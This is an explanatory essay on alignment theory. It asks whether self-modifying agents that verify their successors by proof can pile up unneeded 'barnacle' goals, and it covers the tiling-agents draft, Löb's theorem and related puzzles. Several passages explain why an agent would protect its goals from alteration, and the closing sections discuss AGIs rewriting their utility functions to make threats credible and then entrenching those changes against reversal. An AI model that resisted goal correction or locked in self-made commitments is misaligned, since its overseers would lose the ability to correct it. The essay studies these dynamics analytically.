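# Can a self-modifying agent pile up unneeded goals while keeping its original ones?

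## What does it mean for a self-modifying agent to add to its goals?

A self-modifying agent is a program that can rewrite its own code, including the code that holds its goals. AI safety researchers have mostly worried that such an agent might lose its original goal over many rewrites, but it might also keep that goal and add requirements that nobody needed. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this possibility and calls an arbitrary addition to a successor's goals a "barnacle".

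### Agents, goals and successors

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on their likely effects. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), meant his version of the definition to cover neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. The simplest goal is a condition that an outcome either meets or fails. When goals conflict or can be met to different degrees, economists use a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for better ones. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing machine that also has to play checkers, so it needs a way to weigh one game against the other. An agent's goal system is everything it requires or values when it chooses actions, together with the way its code stores and reads them.

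An agent that rewrites its own code faces much the same decision as one that builds a separate machine and hands over to it. Either way, it must use its present goals to decide what kind of system will act later. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the example of someone who wants a road built and considers attaching stronger arms to lift the paving stones. This amounts to building a new creature with similar goals and stronger arms, and letting it take one's place. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) likewise treats learning over time, making a large self-improvement and building a powerful tool as versions of one delegation problem. An embedded agent is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, so it can alter itself as it can alter anything else. "Successor" therefore covers both the separate machine and the rewritten original.

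### Satisficing and maximising

An agent also needs a rule that turns goals into choices. A satisficing agent accepts any option that meets a standard fixed in advance, without looking for the best one. The main agents in the 2013 draft work this way, accepting an action once they have a proof that its consequences satisfy the goal.

An expected-utility maximiser compares options. For each action *a* it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

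$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose a program drives a family's children to school, and arriving on time is worth 1 and arriving late is worth 0. The motorway gets them there on time with probability 0.92, and the back road with probability 0.97. A maximiser takes the back road. A satisficer with a standard of 0.9 may take either, so something other than its goal determines which. The same is true when an agent chooses a successor. A satisficer may approve many different designs, as long as each meets its standard, while a maximiser rejects any design that it expects to do worse than the best one available, so its goal leaves the choice open only when designs tie for best.

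The usual argument for maximising is that agents following other rules waste resources. Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, so it drives in circles without ever improving its position by its own standards. When he announced the draft, Yudkowsky considered neither maximising nor satisficing adequate for an agent with limited computing power, because such an agent cannot truly maximise and satisficing is too weak.

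### Four kinds of change

The school run also helps distinguish the ways a successor's goals can differ from the original's. Suppose the program's goal is that the children reach the school gate by nine every school day. The program now writes a new version of itself.

The new version might keep the fuel tank at least a quarter full. This is a useful subgoal because an empty tank makes children late. If the family buys an electric car, the program drops the subgoal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) points out that such changes are routine, since an intelligent agent will revise its subgoals whenever it learns something relevant.

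Or the new version might require that every trip include an even number of left turns. The children still arrive by nine, so the original goal is intact, but that goal did not require counting turns, and no new fact about cars or roads will make the requirement lapse. Such a requirement is a barnacle. A subgoal can become a barnacle too, as the fuel rule would if it stayed in the code after the switch to an electric car and the program enforced it for its own sake.

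Goal drift is different because the original goal itself is weakened or replaced. The new version might require arrival by nine on most days, or only that the car leave the house by half past eight. It would then accept trips that the old version would have rejected. Demski and Garrabrant describe a severe case that starts from a subgoal. An agent trying to save the world creates a sub-agent whose only aim is to make money, and the sub-agent proposes plans that would destroy the world to make more. This is worse than adding a goal because the sub-agent isn't bound by the original one.

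Finally, the new version might store "nine o'clock" as 540 minutes after midnight and the school gate as a pair of map coordinates. This represents the same goal differently, and the program still judges every possible trip as it did before. But an error in the conversion can change the goal. If the family lives in Britain and the program stores the deadline as 09:00 Greenwich Mean Time, the deadline will be correct all winter. After the clocks go forward in March, the program will accept arrivals as late as ten, so its goal will have drifted.

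Set notation makes the differences exact. Let *G* be the set of outcomes that meet the original goal, and let *G′* be the set of outcomes that meet the successor's goal. Each outcome is described in full, down to the turns the car takes.

- With a new representation, *G′* = *G*.
- With a barnacle, *G′* = *G* ∩ *B*, where *B* is the set of outcomes that meet the extra requirement. Everything the successor accepts, the original would have accepted too.
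- With goal drift, *G′* contains at least one outcome outside *G*.
- A useful subgoal leaves *G* alone and affects only how the agent goes about reaching it.

Suppose the original agent checks a proposed successor by testing whether meeting the successor's goal guarantees meeting the original goal, that is, whether *G′* lies inside *G*. This check catches goal drift but not the barnacle, because *G* ∩ *B* lies inside *G* whatever *B* is.

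### Barnacles that alter choices and barnacles that do not

The rule about left turns changes what the program does. When the quickest route has three left turns, the car goes another way. A barnacle is choice-altering if it changes at least one choice the agent would make.

Other additions don't change which outcomes satisfy the goal. The program could require arrival by nine and also require arrival by half past nine, or that seven be a prime number. Such barnacles are redundant. They lengthen the description of the goal and may take up some memory and checking time, but *G* ∩ *B* is still *G*. Similarly, adding five points to the utility of every outcome doesn't change the ranking of actions, but adding half a point only for trips with an even number of left turns can reverse it.

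Someone watching an agent's behaviour can easily mistake one sort of addition for the other. Suppose the successor refuses to use ferries, and the family lives in a town without any. The ban has no effect for years, until the family moves to an island and the children have to stay home from school. The definition covers every situation the agent could meet, so the ban was choice-altering from the start, though no record of ordinary school runs would have shown it. The reverse mistake is also possible, because a goal description can grow longer from one version to the next without changing the agent's choices.

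### Why agents might keep their goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the best-known reason to expect a self-modifying agent to keep its goals. It defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present in a sufficiently advanced system unless something explicitly counteracts it. A change to an agent's code affects everything the agent does afterwards. If the change garbles the internal description of its goals, its later actions may fail to achieve its present goals, which Omohundro counts as a catastrophe from the system's present point of view. The agent evaluates the change by its present goals because it has no others. It therefore has reason to study itself before modifying anything, to state its goals explicitly, and to protect that statement from alteration.

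His example in the talk is an agent that loves books. If a random mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would actively work against its original goal, so it has strong reason to refuse the change.

That reason disappears if the change is a harmless addition. Suppose the new version loves books exactly as much as before and also likes the picture frames in the library to hang straight. If straightening frames takes time away from books, the agent's present goal gives it a reason to object, in proportion to the books lost. If no books are lost, the present goal gives it no reason to object. An agent that satisfices has no reason to object even if some books are lost, so long as the new version still meets the standard. Adding a constant to every utility changes no behaviour, and adding a preference that only breaks ties changes very little. Omohundro's claim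 in the talk that any change to a utility function completely changes future behaviour, which would rule out harmless additions, is therefore too strong.

Bostrom states the argument more carefully under the name "goal-content integrity", which makes the gap in it easier to see. He starts from the premise that an agent is more likely to promote its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, and concludes that it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals. But a successor with a few added goals still has the old ones. The premise therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid losing goals, but gives it a reason to avoid gaining one only if the new goal would compete with the old ones.

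Omohundro and Bostrom both discuss cases in which an agent would deliberately change its own goals, sometimes by adding to them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the case of an agent that adds a taste for retribution to its utility function and shows the result to its rivals, so that its threats become credible. In Bostrom's example, an agent adopts honouring its commitments as a final goal to win the trust of trading partners. These additions are not barnacles in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sense, because deterrence and trust help to achieve the original goal. Both authors also allow for deletion: an agent may discard part of its utility function if storing that part takes a lot of resources and it is unlikely ever to matter. A redundant barnacle never matters, so an agent would have reason to drop it even if storing it took few resources. But once a choice-altering barnacle is part of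 the goal system, Omohundro's argument gives the successor a reason to protect it along with everything else.

### The 2013 draft

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff came to barnacles while studying how an agent could trust a successor that reasons the same way it does. They refined the work at MIRI workshops in November 2012, with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano, and in April 2013. An early draft appeared on 6 June 2013, according to *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place. The later version is dated 7 October 2013.

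The "tiling" in the title refers to tiles repeating across a floor. Each agent similarly approves a successor built on the same decision rule, which approves another, and so on. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later description of a research project on the subject, defines tiling more generally: a set of properties tiles if its presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change it. The straightforward way of building such an agent in formal logic runs into a difficulty that the draft calls the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. Much of the draft presents ways around it.

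Because errors compound over many rewrites, the paper studies agents that act on proofs. If every rewrite had an independent 1 per cent chance of ruining the goal, the goal would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves some risk of this kind at every step. A valid proof adds no such risk if its axioms are true. Yudkowsky thought proofs might suit changes to the most sensitive code, such as the parts that represent and interpret goals, at least while the agent is modifying itself inside the predictable environment of a computer chip.

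One early reader doubted that a long line of nearly identical agents was the right model, and thought a self-improving AI would more likely prepare a large change separately and install it all at once. Yudkowsky replied that some modifications would be large and others small, and that small improvements should not force an agent to overhaul its mathematics or its goals. The disagreement also matters for unneeded goals, because an agent that replaces itself twice has far fewer chances to acquire them than one that does so ten thousand times.

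The formalism was not meant as a design for a real AI, and Yudkowsky described its content as very far from how a realistic system would work. He defended it by comparison with chess, where a procedure for perfect play with unlimited computing power is a long way from a working chess computer, but a person who cannot give even that procedure does not yet understand the problem. The draft covers probabilistic environments only through an extension that its abstract calls "very crude", and it leaves open what decision rule a self-modifying agent should use under uncertainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

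## How did the 2013 formal model let extra goals through?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model has a parent agent, A1, which can act on the world directly or build a successor, A0. The numbers count down to A0 because it is the last agent in the line and can only act on the environment, not build another agent. A1 knows how its environment works, and nothing there is random, so it may be able to prove in advance what an action will lead to. It takes an action only when it has such a proof. Extra goals get through because A1 has to prove some things about a successor but not others.

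### What the parent has to prove

*Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a guide to the draft that appeared on LessWrong in December 2013, writes the model with a handful of symbols:

- *G* is the statement that the outcome meets the goal.
- ∅ is the statement that nothing of consequence happens, which is the null outcome. (Elsewhere in mathematics the same sign means the empty set.)
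- ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".
- @*a* means that the agent actually takes action *a*, so @A0 means that A1 builds A0.
- ∀ means "for every", and Acts₀ is the set of actions open to A0.
- □[*φ*] means that a proof of the statement *φ* exists in the formal theory the agent reasons with.

A1's criterion of action, applied to building A0, is that it must be able to prove

$$@\mathrm{A0} \rightarrow (\varnothing \lor G)$$

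The criterion requires that if A1 builds A0, either nothing of consequence happens (the null outcome) or the outcome meets the goal. It must allow the null outcome because A1 usually can't guarantee that A0 will succeed. A0 may search for a good action and never find one, which is acceptable as long as the failure is harmless. The criterion rules out only consequential outcomes that miss the goal.

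A0 works under the same kind of rule. It takes an action only if it has proved that the action leads to the null outcome or the goal. A1 can establish this by reading A0's code:

$$@\mathrm{A0} \rightarrow \forall a \in \mathrm{Acts}_0\,\bigl(@a \rightarrow \Box[\,@a \rightarrow (\varnothing \lor G)\,]\bigr)$$

A1 also has to check that A0 is harmless when idle, meaning that the result is ∅ if A0 takes none of its available actions. It can then argue as follows.

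1. If A0 takes an action, there is a proof that the action leads to ∅ ∨ *G*.
2. Whatever A0 proves is true.
3. So any action A0 takes leads to ∅ ∨ *G*.
4. If A0 takes no action, the result is ∅.
5. So building A0 leads to ∅ ∨ *G*.

Löb's theorem rules out the second line in the most natural version of the model, though the line looks harmless. The barnacle problem is easier to see if we allow A1 that line for now.

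### Why the parent does not predict its successor

A1 never works out which action A0 will take. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require this and call the requirement the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If a parent could predict each of its successor's choices exactly, it could make those choices itself and would gain little by building a cleverer agent. The *Walkthrough* explains that the logic enforces this by letting A1 mention A0's actions only inside a "for every". A1 may verify that A0's motors run only after A0 has a valid proof, but it may not simulate A0 to see what the motors will do. Similarly, the author of a chess program can show that the program makes only legal moves without knowing which moves it will make.

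Suppose an agent controls two computer registers, each holding a number. It earns $20 if it sets them to numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. It earns nothing if it leaves them alone and loses $1,000 for any other result. *G* is the statement that the numbers have the right sum and product, and ∅ is the statement that the registers are untouched. The numbers must be the two solutions of *t*² − 8*t* + 12 = 0, which are 2 and 6, so the agent can write (2, 6) or (6, 2).

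A1 can build A0 without doing this algebra. It only needs to know that A0 will write nothing until it has proved that the new numbers have the right sum and product. A1 then knows that it will earn either $20 or nothing and will not lose $1,000. It doesn't know whether it will earn the $20, or what numbers A0 might write.

### An extra requirement passes the same proof

This argument leaves room for a barnacle. Suppose A0 requires *G* ∧ *B*, where *B* is the extra condition. A0 now acts only when it has proved that the action leads to ∅ ∨ (*G* ∧ *B*). A1 needs just one more line, because

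$$(\varnothing \lor (G \land B)) \rightarrow (\varnothing \lor G)$$

is true whatever *B* is. If the null outcome occurs, the right-hand side holds. If *G* and *B* both hold, then *G* holds, and so does the right-hand side. A1 had to prove that its successor would achieve *G* or do nothing of consequence. It never had to prove that its successor would require *G* and nothing else.

For the registers, let *B* be the condition that the first number is larger than the second. Only (6, 2) now meets A0's goal. A1 can still reason that A0 writes numbers only after proving that they add up to 8, multiply to 12 and have the larger one first. Numbers that meet all three conditions also meet the first two. If A0 writes nothing, the registers stay untouched. So A1 can prove, as before, that building A0 earns either $20 or nothing.

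| Final state of the registers | Payment | Acceptable under A1's goal? | Acceptable under A0's goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | $0 | Yes | Yes |
| (6, 2) | $20 | Yes | Yes |
| (2, 6) | $20 | Yes | No |
| Anything else | −$1,000 | No | No |

The two agents disagree only about (2, 6), where A0 is stricter. The barnacle is still choice-altering, because if A0 finds (2, 6) first, it leaves the registers alone and keeps looking, whereas A1 would have taken the $20.

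A1 doesn't need to predict what its successor, A0, will do, because it proves only that every action A0 takes is acceptable. That statement stays true if A0 takes fewer actions, so the proof doesn't rule out an extra goal, *B*, that restricts what A0 does. In the extreme case, *B* is impossible to meet, such as a requirement that the first number be larger than itself. A0 could then never justify writing anything and would leave the registers untouched forever, but A1 would still have a valid proof that building A0 leads to ∅ ∨ *G*.

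The 2013 criterion lets A0 act *only if* it has a proof that the action leads to ∅ ∨ *G*. A successor that also turns down some actions with such proofs still satisfies the criterion. To notice these missing actions, A1 would also have to prove the converse, that A0 counts an action as acceptable whenever it has such a proof.

If *n* different outcomes meet the original goal, a successor's goal can accept any selection of those outcomes and still pass. There are 2ⁿ selections, and only one of them is the original goal. The register problem has two solutions, so four goals pass: accept either order, only larger number first, only smaller number first, or neither. With twenty acceptable outcomes, more than a million goals pass. These counts don't estimate how often barnacles would appear, because that depends on which designs the agent considers.

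Later in the draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the agents sensors, so that A0 can act on information A1 didn't have. A0 must then prove that an action leads to ∅ ∨ *G* given its sensor readings. In the most direct version, A1 must check every combination of readings, and each on-off sensor doubles the number of combinations. To avoid this, they use set theory to let A1 trust accurate readings in general. The gap remains, because a proof of ∅ ∨ (*G* ∧ *B*) given some reading is also a proof of ∅ ∨ *G* given that reading.

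### Who chooses the extra requirement

The criterion leaves A1 indifferent between the plain successor and the one with a barnacle, so something else must determine which one it builds. The draft divides an agent into a suggester (Σ) and a verifier (Δ). The suggester proposes an action or a successor design, with a proof that it meets the criterion. The agent acts only if the verifier finds the proof valid.

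The split is useful because finding a good action is often much harder than checking one. In the register problem, the suggester could solve the equation, guess at random or run some learned procedure that nobody understands. The verifier only has to check a proof about a sum and a product. When A1 considers building A0, it can therefore focus on A0's verifier and mostly ignore its suggester.

The *Walkthrough* explains why an untrusted suggester is tolerable in this setting. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that new facts never invalidate a proof, so the suggester can't trick the verifier by withholding facts. At worst, it withholds a good proof and the agent does nothing. Probabilistic reasoning lacks this protection. Suppose an agent accepts any bet with an expected value of at least $20, and a coin toss pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The agent takes the bet because its expected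 value is $30. But a suggester that has already seen the coin land tails can withhold that fact and get the agent to accept a bet that is now worth $10.

Even in pure logic, though, the verifier limits the suggester less than this implies. The suggester can't get an unacceptable action approved, but it can propose any acceptable one, including building a successor. Suppose it could propose either the plain A0 or the version that requires the larger number first, both with valid proofs. The verifier would approve whichever design it received, since it has no instruction to compare designs or to prefer the one with fewer requirements. The choice of *B* is therefore left to the suggester, which nobody has reason to trust.

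The suggester doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. It might reuse code that always puts the larger number first, or it might choose the narrower design because fewer cases make proofs easier. In A1, putting the larger number first was an accidental preference of the untrusted suggester. Once A1 has built A0, that preference is part of the criterion that A0's trusted verifier enforces. A0 also applies the criterion to the successors it builds, so additions made in one generation could persist in later ones.

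### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

The second line of A1's argument was that whatever A0 proves is true. Let *T* be the formal theory A0 reasons with, and suppose it includes ordinary arithmetic. The claim is then □[*φ*] → *φ* for every statement *φ*, or in words, "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true". Löb's theorem shows that a consistent *T* can prove this only for statements it can already prove. The argument uses a sentence *L* that amounts to "if there is a proof of *L*, then *φ*". *T* can show that a proof of *L* would yield a proof of *φ*. If *T* also proves □[*φ*] → *φ*, it can show that if there is a proof of *L*, *φ* is true. This is what *L* amounts to, so *T* has proved *L*, and from the existence of this proof it can conclude *φ*. A theory that proved □[*φ*] → *φ* for every *φ* would therefore prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2.

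Self-modifying agents therefore face the Löbian obstacle. If A1 and A0 both reason with *T*, A1 can't conclude that an action is acceptable from the fact that A0 has proved it acceptable, so A1 can't approve even an exact copy of itself. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, a later conference paper, says the obstacle keeps an agent from justifying "even obviously safe rewrites". A parent with a stronger theory can trust a successor with a weaker one, but then every generation has to be weaker than the last, which the *Walkthrough* compares to telomeres shortening as cells divide. The draft offers two ways round this. In one, each theory trusts the next under a condition that always holds, though the theory can't prove that it always does. In the other, the trust depends on an unknown number *k* being above zero, and *k* falls by one with each step.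 The *Walkthrough* considers both technical victories but doesn't consider either a sensible set of beliefs for a real agent. The first can leave an agent convinced that standard set theory is inconsistent.

The barnacle gap is separate from the obstacle, because a barnacle can get through even when the obstacle doesn't arise. A parent whose theory is stronger than that of its successor, A0, doesn't face the obstacle, since it can legitimately conclude that whatever A0 proves is true. But if A0 requires *G* ∧ *B*, the parent still only needs to drop *B* to finish its proof, and all of these theories allow dropping one half of an "and".

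An agent could also face the Löbian obstacle without the barnacle gap, which makes a parent accept successors with requirements it had no use for. If A1 could reliably reject every successor whose goal differed from *G*, it would have no barnacles, but it still couldn't trust a successor that reasoned in A1's own theory. The Löbian obstacle makes a parent reject successors it ought to accept. Removing it increases the number of designs the parent can approve, so if anything it creates more ways for barnacles to get in.

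In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the draft, several readers doubted that the obstacle would trouble a real AI. One observed that evolution had produced humans who seem able to get past it. Another answered that evolution never had to preserve a goal with extreme reliability through a very large number of self-modifications. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but one participant in the 2013 discussion thought that probabilities only weaken the proofs that trust is impossible, without proving that it is possible.

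If the sceptics are right, the Löbian obstacle may be peculiar to agents that act on proofs. The barnacle gap would remain wherever an agent checks only that its successor's results are acceptable. Similarly, an inspector who checks only that a car can't exceed the speed limit will also pass one that can't exceed walking pace.

### The same gap in two simpler models

By June 2017, a forum user called cousin_it had reduced the problem of trusting a successor to a puzzle about chocolate. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a program, X, that must answer one of two questions. Either it says whether it would like some chocolate, or it receives the source code of another program, Y, and says whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a "winner" if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. X can use an oracle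 that determines whether a statement is provable in Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of whole numbers.

One tempting rule makes X accept every program, including those that refuse chocolate. Under this rule, X accepts Y if arithmetic proves that "X is a winner" implies "Y is a winner". If X accepts Y, then X can be a winner only if Y is one too, so a proof that X accepts Y would give X the proof it needs to accept Y. By Löb's theorem, there is then an actual proof that X accepts Y, for any Y. This allows goal drift, since the successor may abandon chocolate altogether.

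A better rule avoids the circle by having X accept Y if arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, and so on. With this rule, X is a winner and accepts both itself and every program that arithmetic proves to be a winner.

X also accepts programs with barnacles, or unneeded goals. The programs in the puzzle only answer the two questions, so a winning program's extra requirement can only affect which successors it accepts. Suppose Y says yes to chocolate, and accepts a successor only if X would accept it and its source code has an even number of lines. X then accepts every successor that Y accepts. So if a chain of successors from Y leads to a program that refuses chocolate, a chain of the same length from X does too, and Y can't lose sooner than X. This is provable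 in arithmetic from the definitions, so X accepts Y.

A variant that someone named Wei proposed by email makes the permission explicit. X accepts Y if arithmetic proves that Y always takes the chocolate and accepts a subset of the successors that X accepts. The program that counts lines meets this condition by construction, as does a program that takes the chocolate and accepts no successor. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* calls the latter too restrictive as a solution to the puzzle, but it is still a winner, and both rules let X hand over to it. A rule that accepted only X's own source code would exclude both programs, though cousin_it thought such a rule too sensitive to implementation details.

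In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) returns to the puzzle and finds a way for a program to accept itself. He works with bots, idealised programs that can act on whether a proof exists in some theory. The paper first calls a bot good if, in every finite chain of accepted successors that starts with it, every bot takes the chocolate. A bot that accepts only successors it can prove good is itself good, provided its theory proves only true statements. But because of Löb's theorem, it can't prove that it is good, so it rejects its own copy.

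Payor's remedy is to change what the bot has to prove. Under the new definition, a bot is good if it takes the chocolate and there is a proof, for each successor it accepts, that the successor is good in this same new sense:

$$\mathrm{good}_{\mathrm{new}}(X) \leftrightarrow X \text{ takes chocolate} \land \forall Y\,\bigl(X \text{ accepts } Y \rightarrow \Box[\mathrm{good}_{\mathrm{new}}(Y)]\bigr)$$

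Suppose the bot takes the chocolate and accepts *Y* exactly when □[good_new(*Y*)] holds. To accept its own copy, it has to prove that if there is a proof that *Y* is good, then there is a proof that *Y* is good. This is trivially true, so the bot accepts itself. It no longer has to show in advance that all future proofs will be correct, only that a proof will exist for each successor.

Payor's bot will also approve a bot with the extra requirement about the number of lines. Suppose a second bot takes the chocolate and accepts *Y* only if □[good_new(*Y*)] holds and *Y* has an even number of lines. To approve this bot, Payor's bot has to prove that if *Y* is provably good and has an even number of lines, then *Y* is provably good, which is again trivial. Payor's approach avoids the obstacle to self-acceptance in this small world, but it still lets extra goals through.

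The examples with line numbers follow from cousin_it's and Payor's definitions, but neither of them mentions added requirements. They were mostly concerned with programs that reject good successors. Payor warns that his solution is brittle because his bot rejects a bot that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, and he asks readers for more examples of bots that should be accepted but aren't.

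## Do extra goals persist and pile up over generations?

The 2013 criterion of action covers a single step, in which a parent approves one successor. The following claims about a long line of successors are inferred from the criterion, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not prove them. The original goal survives any number of additions. Choice-altering barnacles tend to survive too, because each agent holds its successor to all of its own requirements.

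### Why a barnacle is easier to gain than to lose

The register problem needs one more agent to show this. A2 requires only *G*, that the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. It builds A1, which also requires *B*₁, that the larger number come first. A1 then builds A0, which adds another requirement, *B*₂. If each agent can trust the next one's proofs, two implications connect the three goals:

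$$(\varnothing \lor (G \land B_1 \land B_2)) \rightarrow (\varnothing \lor (G \land B_1)) \rightarrow (\varnothing \lor G)$$

A1 approves A0 using the left-hand arrow, and A2 approves A1 using the right-hand arrow. Together, the two arrows guarantee that A0 still serves A2's goal, even though A2 never examined A0. The same guarantee holds over a chain of a thousand approvals.

Removing a requirement is harder. To build a successor that requires only *G*, A1 would have to prove that doing so leads to ∅ ∨ (*G* ∧ *B*₁). It can't, because this successor might write (2, 6), which A1's goal rules out. So A1 rejects it, just as A2 would have rejected a successor that ignored the product of the two numbers. The criterion doesn't take into account which requirement came first, so *B*₁ tiles as well as *G* does, in the terms of *Seeking Collaborators*.

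A1 can let its successor drop *B*₁ if something else guarantees the same effect. For example, a circuit might swap the numbers whenever the smaller one comes first. A successor that required only *G* could then write either pair, and the registers would still end up holding (6, 2). Or the successor might have a stricter requirement that makes *B*₁ unnecessary, such as requiring the first number to exceed the second by at least three. In both cases *B*₁ is gone from the code, but the registers still can't end up holding (2, 6). Someone who counted the requirements in the code would see the goal system getting simpler, even though the agent had regained none of its options.

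Redundant barnacles are easier to remove. If A1 requires *G* and also requires that seven be a prime number, it can prove that any outcome meeting *G* meets both conditions, so a successor without the extra condition meets A1's criterion. The criterion allows A1 to accept such a successor but doesn't require it to look for one. An agent can therefore drop harmless additions but has to keep those that restrict it.

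An agent that acts on proofs can also have a requirement that looks redundant but isn't. Suppose a successor requires that its own formal theory be consistent. If the theory is consistent, this requirement excludes no outcome. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The successor could never prove that an action met all its requirements, so it would never write anything in the registers. Its parent could still approve it by dropping the extra clause as usual.

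### What happens to the options that remain

Let *B*₂ be the condition that the first register hold a number less than five. On its own, this would be tolerable, since it leaves (2, 6). But A1 has already ruled out (2, 6) by requiring the larger number first, and *B*₂ now rules out (6, 2):

| Agent | Requirements | Acceptable ways to earn the $20 |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | *G* | (2, 6) and (6, 2) |
| A1 | *G* and larger number first | (6, 2) |
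| A0 | *G*, larger number first, and first number below five | None |

A0 leaves the registers untouched and earns nothing, even though every proof was valid and each added goal could be met by itself. A1 could have written (6, 2) and earned the $20, but under its criterion it doesn't compare that action with building A0. Later generations couldn't recover either, because even if A0 could build successors, it could approve only those that were sure to do nothing of consequence.

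In general, each version accepts only outcomes that its parent accepted, apart from outcomes that something else already prevents. If *m* outcomes meet the original goal, at most *m* barnacles can each remove at least one of them. Once all *m* are gone, the agent is paralysed. Redundant barnacles have no such limit because they remove no outcomes. For example, an agent can keep adding true statements about prime numbers to its goal until it runs out of memory.

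The limit is of little practical use when *m* is large, because how much each barnacle excludes matters more than the number of barnacles. If 40 independent yes-or-no details of a plan don't matter to the goal, the plan has 2⁴⁰ acceptable versions, or about 1.1 trillion. In principle, an agent could acquire a trillion barnacles that each excluded one version. But 40 barnacles that each fixed one detail would leave only one version, and a 41st could exclude it.

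Barnacles can quickly reduce a program's options. Suppose the school-run program has 1,000 plans that get the children to the gate by nine, with different routes, departure times and stops. If each new barnacle has a 10 per cent chance of excluding any given plan, independently of the other plans and barnacles, an average of 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ plans remain after *n* additions.

| Barnacles added | Plans left, on average | Chance that no plan is left |
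|---|---|---|
| 10 | 349 | Negligible |
| 22 | 98 | Negligible |
| 44 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 66 | 1 | 38% |
| 88 | 0.1 | 91% |

The program needs only one plan each morning, so after 22 additions it might still deliver the children on time every day, even with about nine-tenths of its options gone. Anyone judging it by that record would have little warning of the harm further additions could do.

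The independence assumption matters a great deal. If every barnacle excluded the same 100 plans, 900 would remain no matter how many barnacles the program acquired. If each excluded a different 100, ten barnacles would exclude every plan. Real additions might fall anywhere between these extremes. A designer with one persistent quirk would tend to produce overlapping restrictions, while unrelated mistakes would be more likely to exclude different plans.

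### Where additions might come from

The untrusted suggester is the source closest to the 2013 model. A parent mostly ignores its successor's suggester, so a fault that adds unneeded requirements can pass from one generation to the next without being checked.

An agent might also add requirements deliberately, to influence others. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, extend Omohundro's point about credible threats to cover promises, negotiation and blackmail. They consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities across many fields, that maximises a utility function. In one example, the AGI promises to reward Alice if she plays "Nice", but she plays "Mean" because she foresees that it will gain nothing by rewarding her afterwards. If the AGI visibly changes its utility function to penalise breaking its word heavily,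 she can believe the promise. The change benefits the AGI by the standards of its old utility function.

An agent can't get the same benefit by acting as if it had changed, because Alice responds to what she can see of its goals. Miller and colleagues therefore expect such changes only where other agents can at least partly observe the AGI's utility function and the AGI cares how they treat it. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its goals this way. Among rivals, however, declining to change could also put an agent at a disadvantage. If everyone knows that it could bind itself to honesty, its failure to do so looks suspicious.

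Commitments can also exclude options, as the two register requirements do. In another of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. An agent that changes itself so that it would suffer enormously from receiving less than $80 will probably get its $80 from an ordinary opponent. Counting in whole dollars, it now accepts only 21 of the 101 possible splits. If both agents make this change, no split satisfies them both, so neither gets anything.

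It can be hard for an outside observer to tell a commitment that serves the original goal from an unneeded one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies, so it gives itself an intense dislike of green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal by increasing the total number of paperclips. The dislike would look arbitrary to an observer who didn't know this history.

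A commitment can become an unneeded goal if the rival that prompted it disappears and the commitment remains. It can also rule out more than its purpose requires. For example, an agent might resolve never to give in to blackmail, but the authors point out that blackmail is hard to define. A barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is also making a demand backed by a refusal, and a rule broad enough to cover this case would stop the agent from buying coffee.

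Or an agent might make itself incapable of lying so that others will believe its promises. Later it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. An agent that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals weakness and it loses the castle half the time. If everyone knew the agent might lie, it would suffer only the raids. Depending on the castle's value, the commitment to honesty may now do more harm than good.

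The agent may find such a commitment hard to drop. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could protect its original goal with a clause forbidding later changes that would be worse by the original utility function. But potential allies would trust the AGI less if its earlier versions had made the new goals easier to change, and they would also worry about a hidden mechanism for switching back. The AGI would therefore have reason to use resources to show that its additions are permanent, and to search its own code for anything that might reverse them.

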